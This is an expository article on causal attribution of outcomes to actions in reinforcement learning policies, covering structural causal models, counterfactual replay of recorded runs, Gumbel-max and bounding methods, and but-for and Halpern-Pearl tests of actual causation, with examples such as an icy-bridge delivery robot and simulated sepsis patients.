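# Causal attribution of outcomes to actions in reinforcement learning policies

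## What is being asked when we ask why a policy produced an outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards that depend on the results. Developers have used it to train robot controllers and game players, and now use it to train language models that act as agents, writing code or handling customer requests. The system learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the system currently observes. Causal attribution is the attempt to determine which of a policy's actions caused a particular outcome and how much each one contributed.

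People usually ask why a policy produced an outcome after something goes wrong. A vehicle crashes, or a customer-service agent issues a refund the customer wasn't owed. The log lists every action in order, but you can't tell from the order alone which action mattered. The system may have made its mistake a hundred steps before the crash, or it may have made no mistake and been unlucky. Engineers who want to repair the policy need to know which, and so does anyone deciding who should pay.

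### Agents, policies and runs

The standard description of reinforcement learning consists of an agent and an environment. At each step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward $r_t$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the case where the agent observes the whole state, called a Markov decision process, from the case where it observes only part of it. A robot that sees a maze only through a forward-facing camera has partial observation, since a door in its view could belong to several different places.

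The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Letting it act from a starting state until the task ends yields a run, which most papers call a trajectory: one sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the probability of a run is a product over its steps:

$$p(\text{run}) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

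Chance can affect the outcome through both the policy, which may sample different actions in the same state, and the environment, which may respond differently to the same action.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's illustration, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

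Most training methods work with averages of the return. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ acts. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and $\pi$ acts from then on. The advantage of the action is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. In a chess comparison from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the value rates a position for a player with settled habits, the Q-value rates it once that player has picked the next move, and the advantage is how much the move gains over the habit. All three quantities average over runs that might follow. They are used for temporal credit assignment, which determines how strongly to reinforce each action for later rewards, but they do not show what an action did in the one run that happened.

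The same vocabulary covers language-model agents, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats as policies in a sequential decision process. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a single step, in which the model receives a goal and an observation, then writes its reasoning followed by an action, such as a call to a software tool. The environment then returns the next observation. A reward for the outcome arrives after the last action. The reasoning is also part of the run, so it is another possible cause of a failure.

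### The delivery robot

From here on, we use the example of a delivery robot that can reach its customer by crossing a bridge or by taking a path. The bridge is icy with probability 0.2, and crossing an icy bridge breaks the parcel. The return is 10 if the robot crosses and the parcel stays intact, −5 if the parcel breaks, and 6 if the robot takes the path. In the run we want to explain, the robot crossed and the parcel broke.

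A second version has two bridges. Either both are icy or neither is, and the policy crosses the second bridge only if it has not crossed the first. As before, the robot crossed the first bridge and the parcel broke. Although the robot never touched the second bridge in that run, the bridge's presence complicates the most obvious test of causation, which is whether the outcome would have occurred without the action.

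### Structural causal models

To reason about what would have happened, one needs a model of how the variables depend on each other. The usual choice is a structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of the variables of interest, some noise variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation per variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. For the robot with one bridge, write $I$ for ice, $A$ for the action and $R$ for the return:

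$$I \leftarrow U_I, \qquad A \leftarrow f_\pi(U_A), \qquad R \leftarrow \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } A = \text{cross},\ I = 0 \\ -5 & \text{if } A = \text{cross},\ I = 1 \\ 6 & \text{if } A = \text{path} \end{cases}$$

Here $U_I$ equals 1 with probability 0.2, and $U_A$ is the policy's random draw. Changing the action changes the return, but the arrows run only one way, so editing the return in the log does not affect the action.

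Longer decision processes can be described in the same way. Murphy points out that an environment with random transitions is equivalent to a deterministic function with a random input, $s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t, \epsilon_t)$. Once every noise term has a value, the equations determine the whole run.

An intervention replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. If $A \leftarrow \text{path}$ replaces the policy's equation, the ice still forms or fails to form as before. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the noise at the values it had in the actual run, make the intervention and recompute everything downstream. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about an intervention. Once the driver has braked hard and there has been no accident, whether the braking prevented one is a question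 about a counterfactual.

Logs alone can be misleading even about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else, and where age itself hinders recovery. When the second treatment's penalty is set at 0.2 in their model, the records show no recoveries under the first treatment and 25 percent under the second. Yet 40 percent of patients would recover if everyone received the first treatment, and only 20 percent if everyone received the second. The better treatment looks worse in the records because physicians gave it only to the oldest patients, who were less likely to recover. A policy's logs carry the same risk because the policy also picks actions according to the situation, so an action it takes only in desperate situations will look harmful.

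### Four questions

"Why did the policy produce this outcome?" can mean at least four things. For the robot, they are:

1. Why did the policy choose to cross?
2. Did crossing cause the parcel to break in this run?
3. Does crossing tend to break parcels?
4. What made the policy one that crosses?

Explaining a choice means finding what in the situation, or in the policy's internal processing, led to the action. Such an explanation makes sense even when nothing has gone wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains the choices of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. To explain why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, the method contrasts the agent's one depot with the three it would have if barracks were the better choice, and links the depots to the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. In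 a study with 120 participants, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than those who received simpler ones, though the effect on trust was not statistically significant.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) starts from a failure, but its method still explains the policy's processing. It splits a failure-warning score into contributions from features inside the network. In one episode, the explanation is that the gripper closed too early: the network selected the closing action when none of its features yet marked the bowl as reachable. The score alone cannot establish whether the robot would have grasped the bowl by closing the gripper later.

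To find out whether an action caused the outcome of a run, one has to consider the same run with a different action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a run of a language-model agent, resamples one step from the same policy and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. This measurement doesn't depend on why the policy chose the original step. For example, a driving policy may swerve for a good reason and cause a crash by doing so, or it may swerve because of a shadow when the crash would have happened anyway.

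Claims about what an action tends to do require evidence from many runs. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add random disturbances to a policy's actions while it operates, record the effect on total reward, and fit a simplified causal model to the results. In pendulum control and robot table tennis, this method revealed biases and failure modes of the trained policies. These findings describe how a policy generally behaves, and an engineer could know them without knowing why a particular rally ended as it did.

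Asking how a policy came to act as it does is a question about its history: the reward function, the experience it trained on and, for a language-model agent, its instructions. Research on explanation doesn't always separate this question from the others. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying them. It sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. An earlier survey it describes groups methods that show the past experiences behind a behaviour with methods that examine the components of the decision process.

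### One run and many runs

Philosophers distinguish token (or actual) causation, which concerns a particular event, from type causation, which concerns kinds of event. Courts make the same distinction. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. According to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021), the plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes (the general claim) and then that it caused theirs (the specific claim). The court held that they had not established the general claim for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it was willing to consider it for 80. It rejected the specific claim in the two test cases.

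Data on many patients bear directly on the general claim, but less directly on the individual one. Dawid and Musio consider a plaintiff, Juanita, who took 80 milligrams of the drug daily for three years and developed diabetes. Nobody disputes either fact, but it is uncertain whether the drug caused the diabetes. No study of other patients can show what Juanita's health would have been if she had never taken the drug, so such studies can typically only put bounds on the probability that the drug was responsible. John Stuart Mill remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are easier to study than the causes of effects, a warning that, according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), has mostly gone unheeded.

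A causal claim can be true of a particular case but false in general, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. In Halpern's *Actual Causality*, a driver admits that it was pouring and that he was drunk, but blames his accident on faulty brakes and sues the manufacturer. Rain and drunk driving do cause accidents, but the driver claims they didn't cause this one.

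The same problem arises with policies. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) describes an agent on a line that pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle sits behind it at position 20. Obstacles can stop blocks in that world, but this one did not affect this push. *Type and Token Causality* makes the general point that some causal relationships are active only in certain states, so a model of what usually affects what can be wrong about single events.

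If someone has recorded a simulator's random draws, we can put the policy back in the same situation and try the other action, which we can't do with Juanita.

### The outcome and the alternative

Even a well-posed question about one run has no answer until someone specifies two more things, and the first is the alternative. We could ask whether Juanita developed diabetes because she took 80 milligrams of the drug rather than 40, or because she took it for three years rather than two. Each question compares the actual world with a different imagined one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul smokes a pack a day and gets lung cancer. Smoking one pack rather than none is a cause of his cancer, but smoking one pack rather than two seems not to be. Some philosophers conclude that a full causal claim has four parts: the cause, the alternative to that cause, the effect,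 and the alternative to that effect.

The question must also specify the outcome. Dawid and Musio ask whether Juanita's outcome is diabetes at any time or diabetes within a year of stopping the drug. The wording matters especially for death, because everybody dies. An exposure can explain when or how someone died, but not why they died at all. Similarly, suppose a language-model agent misreads an invoice and refunds 500 dollars where 50 was due. The misreading caused the wrong amount but not the refund itself, which the customer would have received anyway. For the delivery robot, a broken parcel and a return of −5 are the same outcome, while a return below 10 is a different outcome that the path also produces.

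People often choose the alternative based on what they expected, without noticing that they do. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Byron promises to water a neighbour's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. People readily name Byron's failure as a cause, but hardly ever name that of Chris, another neighbour who didn't water it but had made no promise. Byron's promise led people to expect him to water the plant, so they compare what happened with what would have happened if he had.

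For a policy, somebody has to choose explicitly which alternative actions to compare against, because a vehicle could have steered or braked in countless other ways at every moment. The baseline policy supplies these alternatives. It might be a careful human driver, an earlier version of the software, or the same policy sampled again. A vehicle's late braking may have caused the collision if the baseline driver brakes a second earlier, but it may have saved a life if the baseline driver never brakes.

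## Replaying a run with one action changed

The delivery robot crossed the bridge and broke its parcel. To find out whether crossing caused the break, we would like to send the robot along the path on the same morning, with the same ice on the bridge. A causal model of the run lets us calculate what would have happened.

The calculation for one bridge takes two lines. It is harder when nobody recorded the noise, and harder still because causal models that fit the same data perfectly can give different predictions of what the other action would have led to.

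### Writing a run as equations

We can't replay a run from transition probabilities alone, since they give how often each next state follows, not which one would have followed this time. We need the environment's transitions in their other form, as a fixed function with a noise term. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, write the observations and the policy's choices in the same way. For an agent that observes only part of the state, the equations are:

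$$S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U^S_t), \qquad O_t = f_O(S_t, U^O_t), \qquad A_t = f_\pi(H_t, U^A_t)$$

Here $O_t$ is the observation, $H_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, and each $U$ is a separate random draw. The policy is one of the equations, so running a different policy $\mu$ means replacing $f_\pi$ with $f_\mu$ and leaving the other equations unchanged.

This rewriting is always possible. Suppose the next state has three possible values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of those lengths, draw a uniform random number, and return the value whose piece contains it. The order of the pieces doesn't affect the probabilities, but it will greatly affect the counterfactuals.

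*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the construction to several agents. It adds an equation for each agent's information state, which is what the agent remembers from earlier steps and uses to choose its next action. If we change an early action, the agents' information states change too, which can change their later actions.

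### Infer, change, recompute

With the equations in hand, a replay takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from the recorded run. If several noise values could have produced the run, find the probability of each.
2. Replace the equation for the action in question with the alternative action.
3. Recompute the run from the altered equations and the inferred noise.

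In the one-bridge example, the parcel could only have broken if the bridge was icy, so we infer $I = 1$ with certainty. We set the action to the path and recompute the return, which is 6.

The total counterfactual effect is the difference between this result and what actually happened. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define it for a recorded run $\tau$, an alternative action $a'$ and an outcome $Y$ as

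$$\text{TCFE} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a'} \mid \tau\,] - Y(\tau)$$

where $Y_{a'}$ is the outcome with the action set to $a'$. For the robot, the effect is $6 - (-5) = 11$. The formula contains an expectation because a run often leaves some of the noise undetermined. In that case we draw many noise settings that fit the run, recompute the outcome under each, and average. In one simulated case from the same paper, a clinician followed an AI system's advice at step 10 and put a sepsis patient on mechanical ventilation, and the treatment failed. Had the clinician given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the estimated chance of success was 82 percent.

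The effect is total because everything after the changed action may respond to it, including later decisions by the clinician and the AI system. In the example of the robot with two bridges, stopping the robot from crossing the first bridge has a total counterfactual effect of zero, because its policy then sends it over the second, which is just as icy, and the parcel breaks anyway.

Rerunning the robot with fresh noise measures the average effect of switching to the path, rather than the effect in the recorded run. Crossing returns $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 7$ on average and the path always returns 6, so switching lowers the average return by 1. In the recorded run, switching would have gained 11. Switching gains 11 in the fifth of crossings that meet ice and loses 4 in the rest, which averages to $0.2 \times 11 - 0.8 \times 4 = -1$. Buesing and colleagues prove in general that,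 if the model is correct, counterfactual results averaged over recorded runs equal the results of intervening with fresh noise. An engineer would use the −1 to decide whether the robot should keep using the bridge and the 11 to explain this broken parcel.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, add that an agent learning from its own experience can use ordinary conditional probabilities to estimate the average effect of switching actions, because it knows everything that influenced its choice. Those probabilities are not enough when the question also takes the recorded outcome into account, as when a player who passed and failed to score asks whether a shot would have gone in. The failure is evidence about the conditions at that moment, and applying that evidence to the imagined shot requires a model of the noise.

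### Why transition probabilities do not settle the answer

We knew from the robot's equations that one patch of ice decides the result of crossing. Usually we know only how often each action succeeds. Suppose the robot now works indoors and must choose between two lifts. Each gets it to its floor on time on half of all trips. It took the left lift and arrived late. Would the right lift have been on time?

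| Noise behind the two lifts | Left lift is on time when | Right lift is on time when | Chance that the right lift would have been on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | $U < 0.5$ | $U < 0.5$ | 0 |
| Opposite | $U < 0.5$ | $U \geq 0.5$ | 1 |
| Independent | $U_L < 0.5$ | $U_R < 0.5$ | 0.5 |

Each row could correspond to a different physical arrangement. Both lifts might share one unreliable power supply, a switch might power only one lift at a time, or each lift might have its own faulty supply. Each lift is on time half the time in all three cases, so the transition probabilities are identical. More trips won't distinguish the cases if the robot observes only the lift it takes. Inspecting the wiring or putting a camera on the other lift could, because either would give information about the noise.

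*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses two small models to prove that, for continuous outcomes, the distribution of outcomes after each action does not determine how switching actions would change a particular run. In both models, $U$ is normally distributed with mean zero. In the first model, both actions lead to the outcome $U$. In the second, one action leads to $U$ and the other to $-U$. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both models, but switching from one action to the other changes nothing in the first model and changes the outcome from $U$ to $-U$, a difference of $-2U$, in the second. Logs can therefore determine the average effect of switching, but not how often switching would have done harm.

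With more than two outcomes, even the order in which a programmer lists them can change the result of a replay. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states. The action taken leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In the recorded run, the next state was 2. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and in that range the alternative leads to state 3. If we swap the places of states 3 and 4, the same random number leads to state 4, and we could not determine from any data which order is right.

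### Assumptions that single out a model

Oberst and Sontag found one of those answers harder to believe. The alternative action makes state 3 less likely than before and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, so why should it turn a 2 into a 3? They propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such cases. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred, with probability $p_i$ under the actual action and $p'_i$ under the alternative. Then the alternative would not have led to a different outcome $j$ if

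$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \;\geq\; \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

A different outcome can replace the one that occurred only if the alternative action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than that of the observed outcome. In the four-state example, the factors are 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3, and 2.5 for state 4. State 2 occurred, and only state 4 has a larger factor, so the replayed run would reach either state 2 again or state 4.

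Stability alone does not say how likely each of the two is. For that, Oberst and Sontag use a Gumbel-max model, in which the outcome is

$$Y = \arg\max_j \,\{\log P(Y = j \mid x) + g_j\}, \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

where $x$ is the state and action, and each $u_j$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Every possible outcome receives a random bonus $g_j$, and the one with the highest total occurs. The odd-looking formula for the bonus makes each outcome occur with exactly the right probability. To replay a step, we draw sets of bonuses and keep those under which the recorded outcome would have won. We then add the same bonuses to the log-probabilities for the alternative action and see which outcome wins now. In the four-state example, this gives state 2 a probability of about 0.77 and state 4 about 0.23.

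Gumbel-max models are popular because they work with any discrete process and need no further choices from the user. But they assume stability, which is a strong claim about the world. For the two lifts, both factors equal 1, so stability implies that the right lift would certainly have been late, which is correct if the lifts share a power supply but not otherwise.

Gumbel-max models can also give odd answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a recorded step that could have led to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and led to state 1. From the state being compared, the next state is 0 with probability 0.4 or 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max replay raises the probability of state 2 to 0.65, although state 2 was possible in the recorded step and did not occur. The paper adds a condition called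 counterfactual monotonicity, under which the outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the replay and a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely. This condition returns the probability of state 2 to 0.6. It seems reasonable, but the switch that feeds one lift at a time would violate it.

In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) define a wider family of models that includes Gumbel-max. They argue for choosing among these models by a measurable criterion, such as the lowest variance when estimating treatment effects, rather than by intuition. Low variance saves computation, but it isn't evidence that the chosen model matches the real mechanism, such as whether the lifts share a supply.

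*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes noise monotonicity, which means that the values of each variable have an order and a higher noise value never produces a lower value of the variable, whatever the state and action. Given the order, the transition and action probabilities determine every counterfactual. The assumption is easiest to accept when the order is meaningful, as with a patient's blood pressure. It then implies that a patient who had bad luck on one drug would have had equally bad luck on another. This rules out patients who do badly on the first drug because of something that would have made the second work well.

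Many variables have no natural order. Ordering the four states as 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a noise-monotonic model whose answer is state 3, which stability excludes. So noise monotonicity and stability can contradict each other on the same data. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested wrong orders in a game where six agents move up, down or straight through a graph. Their estimates of causal effects could be far off when they assumed a wrong order of the three moves. The error was relatively low when they exactly reversed the correct order, as expected, because a reversed order still matches unlucky outcomes with each other.

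One could also assume that each action has its own independent noise. The recorded outcome then carries no information about the alternative, so replaying that step gives the same answer as a fresh draw. This assumption may suit two lifts with separate wiring, but it makes little sense when the actions face common conditions. If the delivery robot could cross the bridge quickly or slowly, independent noise would allow the bridge to be icy for the fast crossing and dry for the slow one at the same moment.

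Most of these models also treat noise as independent across steps. That excludes lasting hidden conditions, such as a worn tyre or an undiagnosed illness, unless the state includes them.

### Bounds in place of a single number

Someone who can't defend any of these assumptions can still ask which answers are possible. Let $q$ be the probability of the recorded outcome under the action taken, and $p'$ the probability of some other outcome under the alternative. If we assume nothing about how the noise links the two actions, the chance that the alternative would have produced that other outcome lies between

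$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{p' + q - 1}{q}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p'}{q}\right)$$

For the two lifts, $q$ and $p'$ are both 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1 and we learn nothing from them. But if the right lift were on time on 90 percent of trips, the bounds would be 0.8 and 1, and we could blame the choice of lift with some confidence without knowing the wiring.

In a larger process, one can in principle find bounds by searching over all probability distributions on the possible rules that assign a next state to each combination of state and action. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|S|^{|S||A|}$ such rules, which is $10^{40}$ for ten states and four actions. Lally and colleagues proved that for Markov decision processes the search reduces to short formulas, which made their method 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max replay.

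Bounds computed without assumptions are often too wide to be useful. In Lally and colleagues' three-state example, the search returns bounds of 0 to 1 for both possible next states, and such gaps compound over a long run. They therefore add two assumptions, stability and monotonicity, which shrink the bounds in that example to the single values 0.4 and 0.6. Their method is robust across all causal models that satisfy both assumptions, but only those. Applied to the two lifts, it would report with certainty that the right lift would have been late.

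People usually estimate the transition probabilities from a limited number of runs, which adds a second source of doubt. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each estimate with a confidence interval and compute bounds that hold for every process within the intervals. In a grid-world test, they bounded the return that an optimal policy would have earned in place of the recorded one. The optimal policy's true average return was 333.

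| Runs used to estimate the transitions | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Transition probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More logged data narrows the gap from 215 to 148, but even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would leave a gap of 138, because the causal model would still be unknown.

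The same paper compares policies chosen to improve on recorded runs, scoring each by its worst case over the causal models that the method allows. In Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery ice, policies based on the bounds scored 34.6 on average, and those based on a Gumbel-max model scored −4.8. The scoring explains part of this gap, because only the policies based on the bounds were chosen to do well in the worst case. Still, the size of the gap shows how badly a recommendation can turn out when the assumed causal model is wrong.

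### When the simulator can be reset

Many policies train and fail in simulators, where much of this difficulty disappears. Yang and colleagues describe copying the simulator at the chosen moment, keeping the same random seed (the number from which the program generates its random draws), and executing a different action. This removes the need to infer the noise, since the program will produce it again.

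Reusing the random seed may not reproduce the same chance events after an action is changed. For example, if a skid uses one extra random number and the changed action avoids the skid, every later draw shifts by one place, and the pedestrian who crossed the road in the recorded run may never appear. To prevent this, the simulator needs a separate stream of random numbers for each source of chance, so that the car's actions don't affect the pedestrian's draw.

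The replay should also reuse the policy's own random draws. These are easy to save even when the environment is the real world, because the developer controls the sampling code. For a language-model agent, they include the draw used to sample each token. If we redraw them for later steps while keeping the environment's noise, averages over many runs remain correct, as Buesing and colleagues prove, but a single replay then shows what the policy might have done next rather than what it would have done.

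Shared noise also makes comparisons cheaper. If we try two plans $M$ times each, the variance of the estimated difference in return is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{M}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two returns and $\rho$ is their correlation under shared noise. With independent noise, $\rho$ is zero. If the standard deviations are equal and $\rho$ is 0.9, replaying both plans under shared noise gives the same precision with a tenth of the runs.

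A reset gives the correct counterfactual for the simulator, which may not be the correct one for the world. If the simulator samples the next state by dividing an interval into one piece per possible state and picking the piece that a random number falls in, the order of the pieces determines what the other action would have done. The programmer probably never thought about that order. The problem doesn't arise where the simulator represents the actual sources of chance, such as ice or a gust of wind, and computes the rest by fixed rules.

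### When the environment model is learned

Without a simulator, one has to learn the equations from data, and any errors in them carry over to the replay. Replaying a recorded run can still be more accurate than generating new runs from scratch. Buesing and colleagues tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. They hid most of the board by blanking each tile with probability 0.9 at every step. The rules of movement are deterministic, so the model only had to learn the hidden starting layout. Many of the layouts it generated from scratch were impossible to solve, and the resulting estimates of policy performance were badly wrong. The estimates were accurate when it inferred the layout from a full recorded run of 50 steps.

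Buesing and colleagues tested replay under favourable conditions, giving their model the true rules of the game and access to the full boards during training. They warn that a model that infers the noise badly may attribute an outcome to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, and so overestimate how well the alternatives would have done.

Oberst and Sontag constructed an example in which a learned model is wrong in this way. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients under a good treatment policy, removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a model from the remaining data. They then trained a new policy on the model. Standard evaluation methods and Gumbel-max replay both rated the new policy above the old one, although the new policy was much worse. According to the model, about 10 percent of the runs involved a patient who died but would most likely have lived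 under the new policy.

Inspecting those runs exposed the mistake. In the replays of one run, the new policy stopped treatment and the patient left hospital soon afterwards, although the full record showed dangerously low glucose. The model had no access to glucose, so it had learned that patients whose other three vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops. A doctor could spot this error from the patient's chart, but an average score would have hidden it.

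Yang and colleagues propose a learned model made for replay, intended for robot arms that push and grasp objects. From a recorded movement, it infers hidden properties such as mass and friction, along with the noise of that moment. For each alternative movement, it then predicts which objects will touch and how strongly they'll affect each other. To limit errors, it predicts only the difference between the two actions and adds that to what was actually observed:

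$$\hat S_{t+1}(a') = S_{t+1} + \big[\Phi(\xi, a') - \Phi(\xi, a)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the learned model, $\xi$ is the inferred physical situation, and $a$ and $a'$ are the actual and alternative actions. Any error that affects both predictions equally cancels out, and objects that neither action would reach keep their recorded positions.

Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary logs can't determine how the outcomes of different actions are related, so another source of information is needed. They rely partly on a consistency check during training, which involves predicting the alternative outcome, inferring the situation back from it, and confirming that the original action still leads to the original outcome. But both models in their proof, one where the actions' outcomes agree and one where they are opposite, would pass this check. Training on pairs of runs from a copied simulator supplies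 the missing information, at least about the simulator. Yang and colleagues propose experiments comparing training with and without such pairs, but they report no results.

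## Tests for whether an action was an actual cause

A replay shows what would have happened after a different action, but we still need a rule for deciding which actions count as causes. In the two-bridge example, the parcel would still have broken if the robot had stayed off the first bridge. But the parcel broke while the robot was crossing that bridge, and most people would say the crossing caused the break.

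A definition of actual cause specifies which variables we may change, which we must hold fixed, and what must then happen to the outcome. We compare three definitions, assuming we know the equations and the noise of the run. We count only actions as causes because retraining can change the policy's actions, but not the ice that also helped break the parcel.

### The but-for test

In law, an act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues state the test for sets of actions in a run. A set of actions is a but-for cause of an outcome if:

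1. the agents took those actions and the outcome occurred;
2. there are alternative actions that would have prevented the outcome, had the agents taken them instead;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant actions from a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a dropped cigarette that starts a fire. Without the condition, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause of the fire.

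With one icy bridge, crossing passes the test by itself. With two, let $A_1$ and $A_2$ equal 1 if the robot crosses the first and second bridge, and let $B$ equal 1 if the parcel breaks:

$$A_2 \leftarrow 1 - A_1, \qquad B \leftarrow I \cdot \max(A_1, A_2)$$

In the recorded run, $I = 1$, $A_1 = 1$, $A_2 = 0$ and $B = 1$. If we set $A_1$ to 0, the policy sets $A_2$ to 1 and the parcel still breaks. To save the parcel we have to set both actions to 0, so the but-for cause is the pair of facts that the robot crossed the first bridge and did not cross the second. Including the second fact is odd, because staying off the second bridge did not harm the parcel, and the change that saves the parcel leaves $A_2$ at 0.

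Philosophers call this situation preemption, because one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Neither throw is a but-for cause, since the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model also includes whose rock hits, the test returns four but-for causes. Each is a pair of facts, such as that Suzy threw and Billy's rock did not hit.

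In overdetermination, two causes operate together and each would have been enough alone. Halpern describes a dry forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. The but-for cause is again a pair, but here that seems fair because both events did start the fire. The answer can also depend on amounts. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, only the two together are. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the only but-for cause.

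### Holding other events as they were

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that was meant to handle preemption, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is the one that, according to Chuck and colleagues, researchers now use most. It keeps the first and third conditions of the but-for test and relaxes the second. We may now hold some other variables at the values they actually took while we change the suspected cause. These held variables are the contingency. To write this as a formula, let $Y$ equal 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. We then look for alternative actions $\vec a'$, and for variables to hold at their actual values $\vec w^*$, that give

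$$Y_{\vec a',\,\vec w^*}(\vec u) = 0$$

The left side is the result of replaying the run with its own noise $\vec u$ after making both of these settings.

In the two-bridge example, we hold the second step at "don't cross" and change the first. The robot then crosses neither bridge and the parcel survives, so crossing the first bridge is a cause by itself, with the second step as its contingency. The definition also counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle stays whole. Nothing we could hold at its actual value would make the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw.

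The older versions also let the contingency take values that never occurred. In the forest fire, that makes the lightning a cause by itself, because we may imagine that the arsonist dropped no match. But it also allows causes that nobody would accept. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and candidate C gets none. We may imagine eight of A's voters switching to C, leaving A with nine votes and C with eight. If one of B's voters then switched to C, A would only tie. So B's voters count as causes of A's victory just because C was on the ballot. The modified definition rules this out, since nobody actually voted for C.

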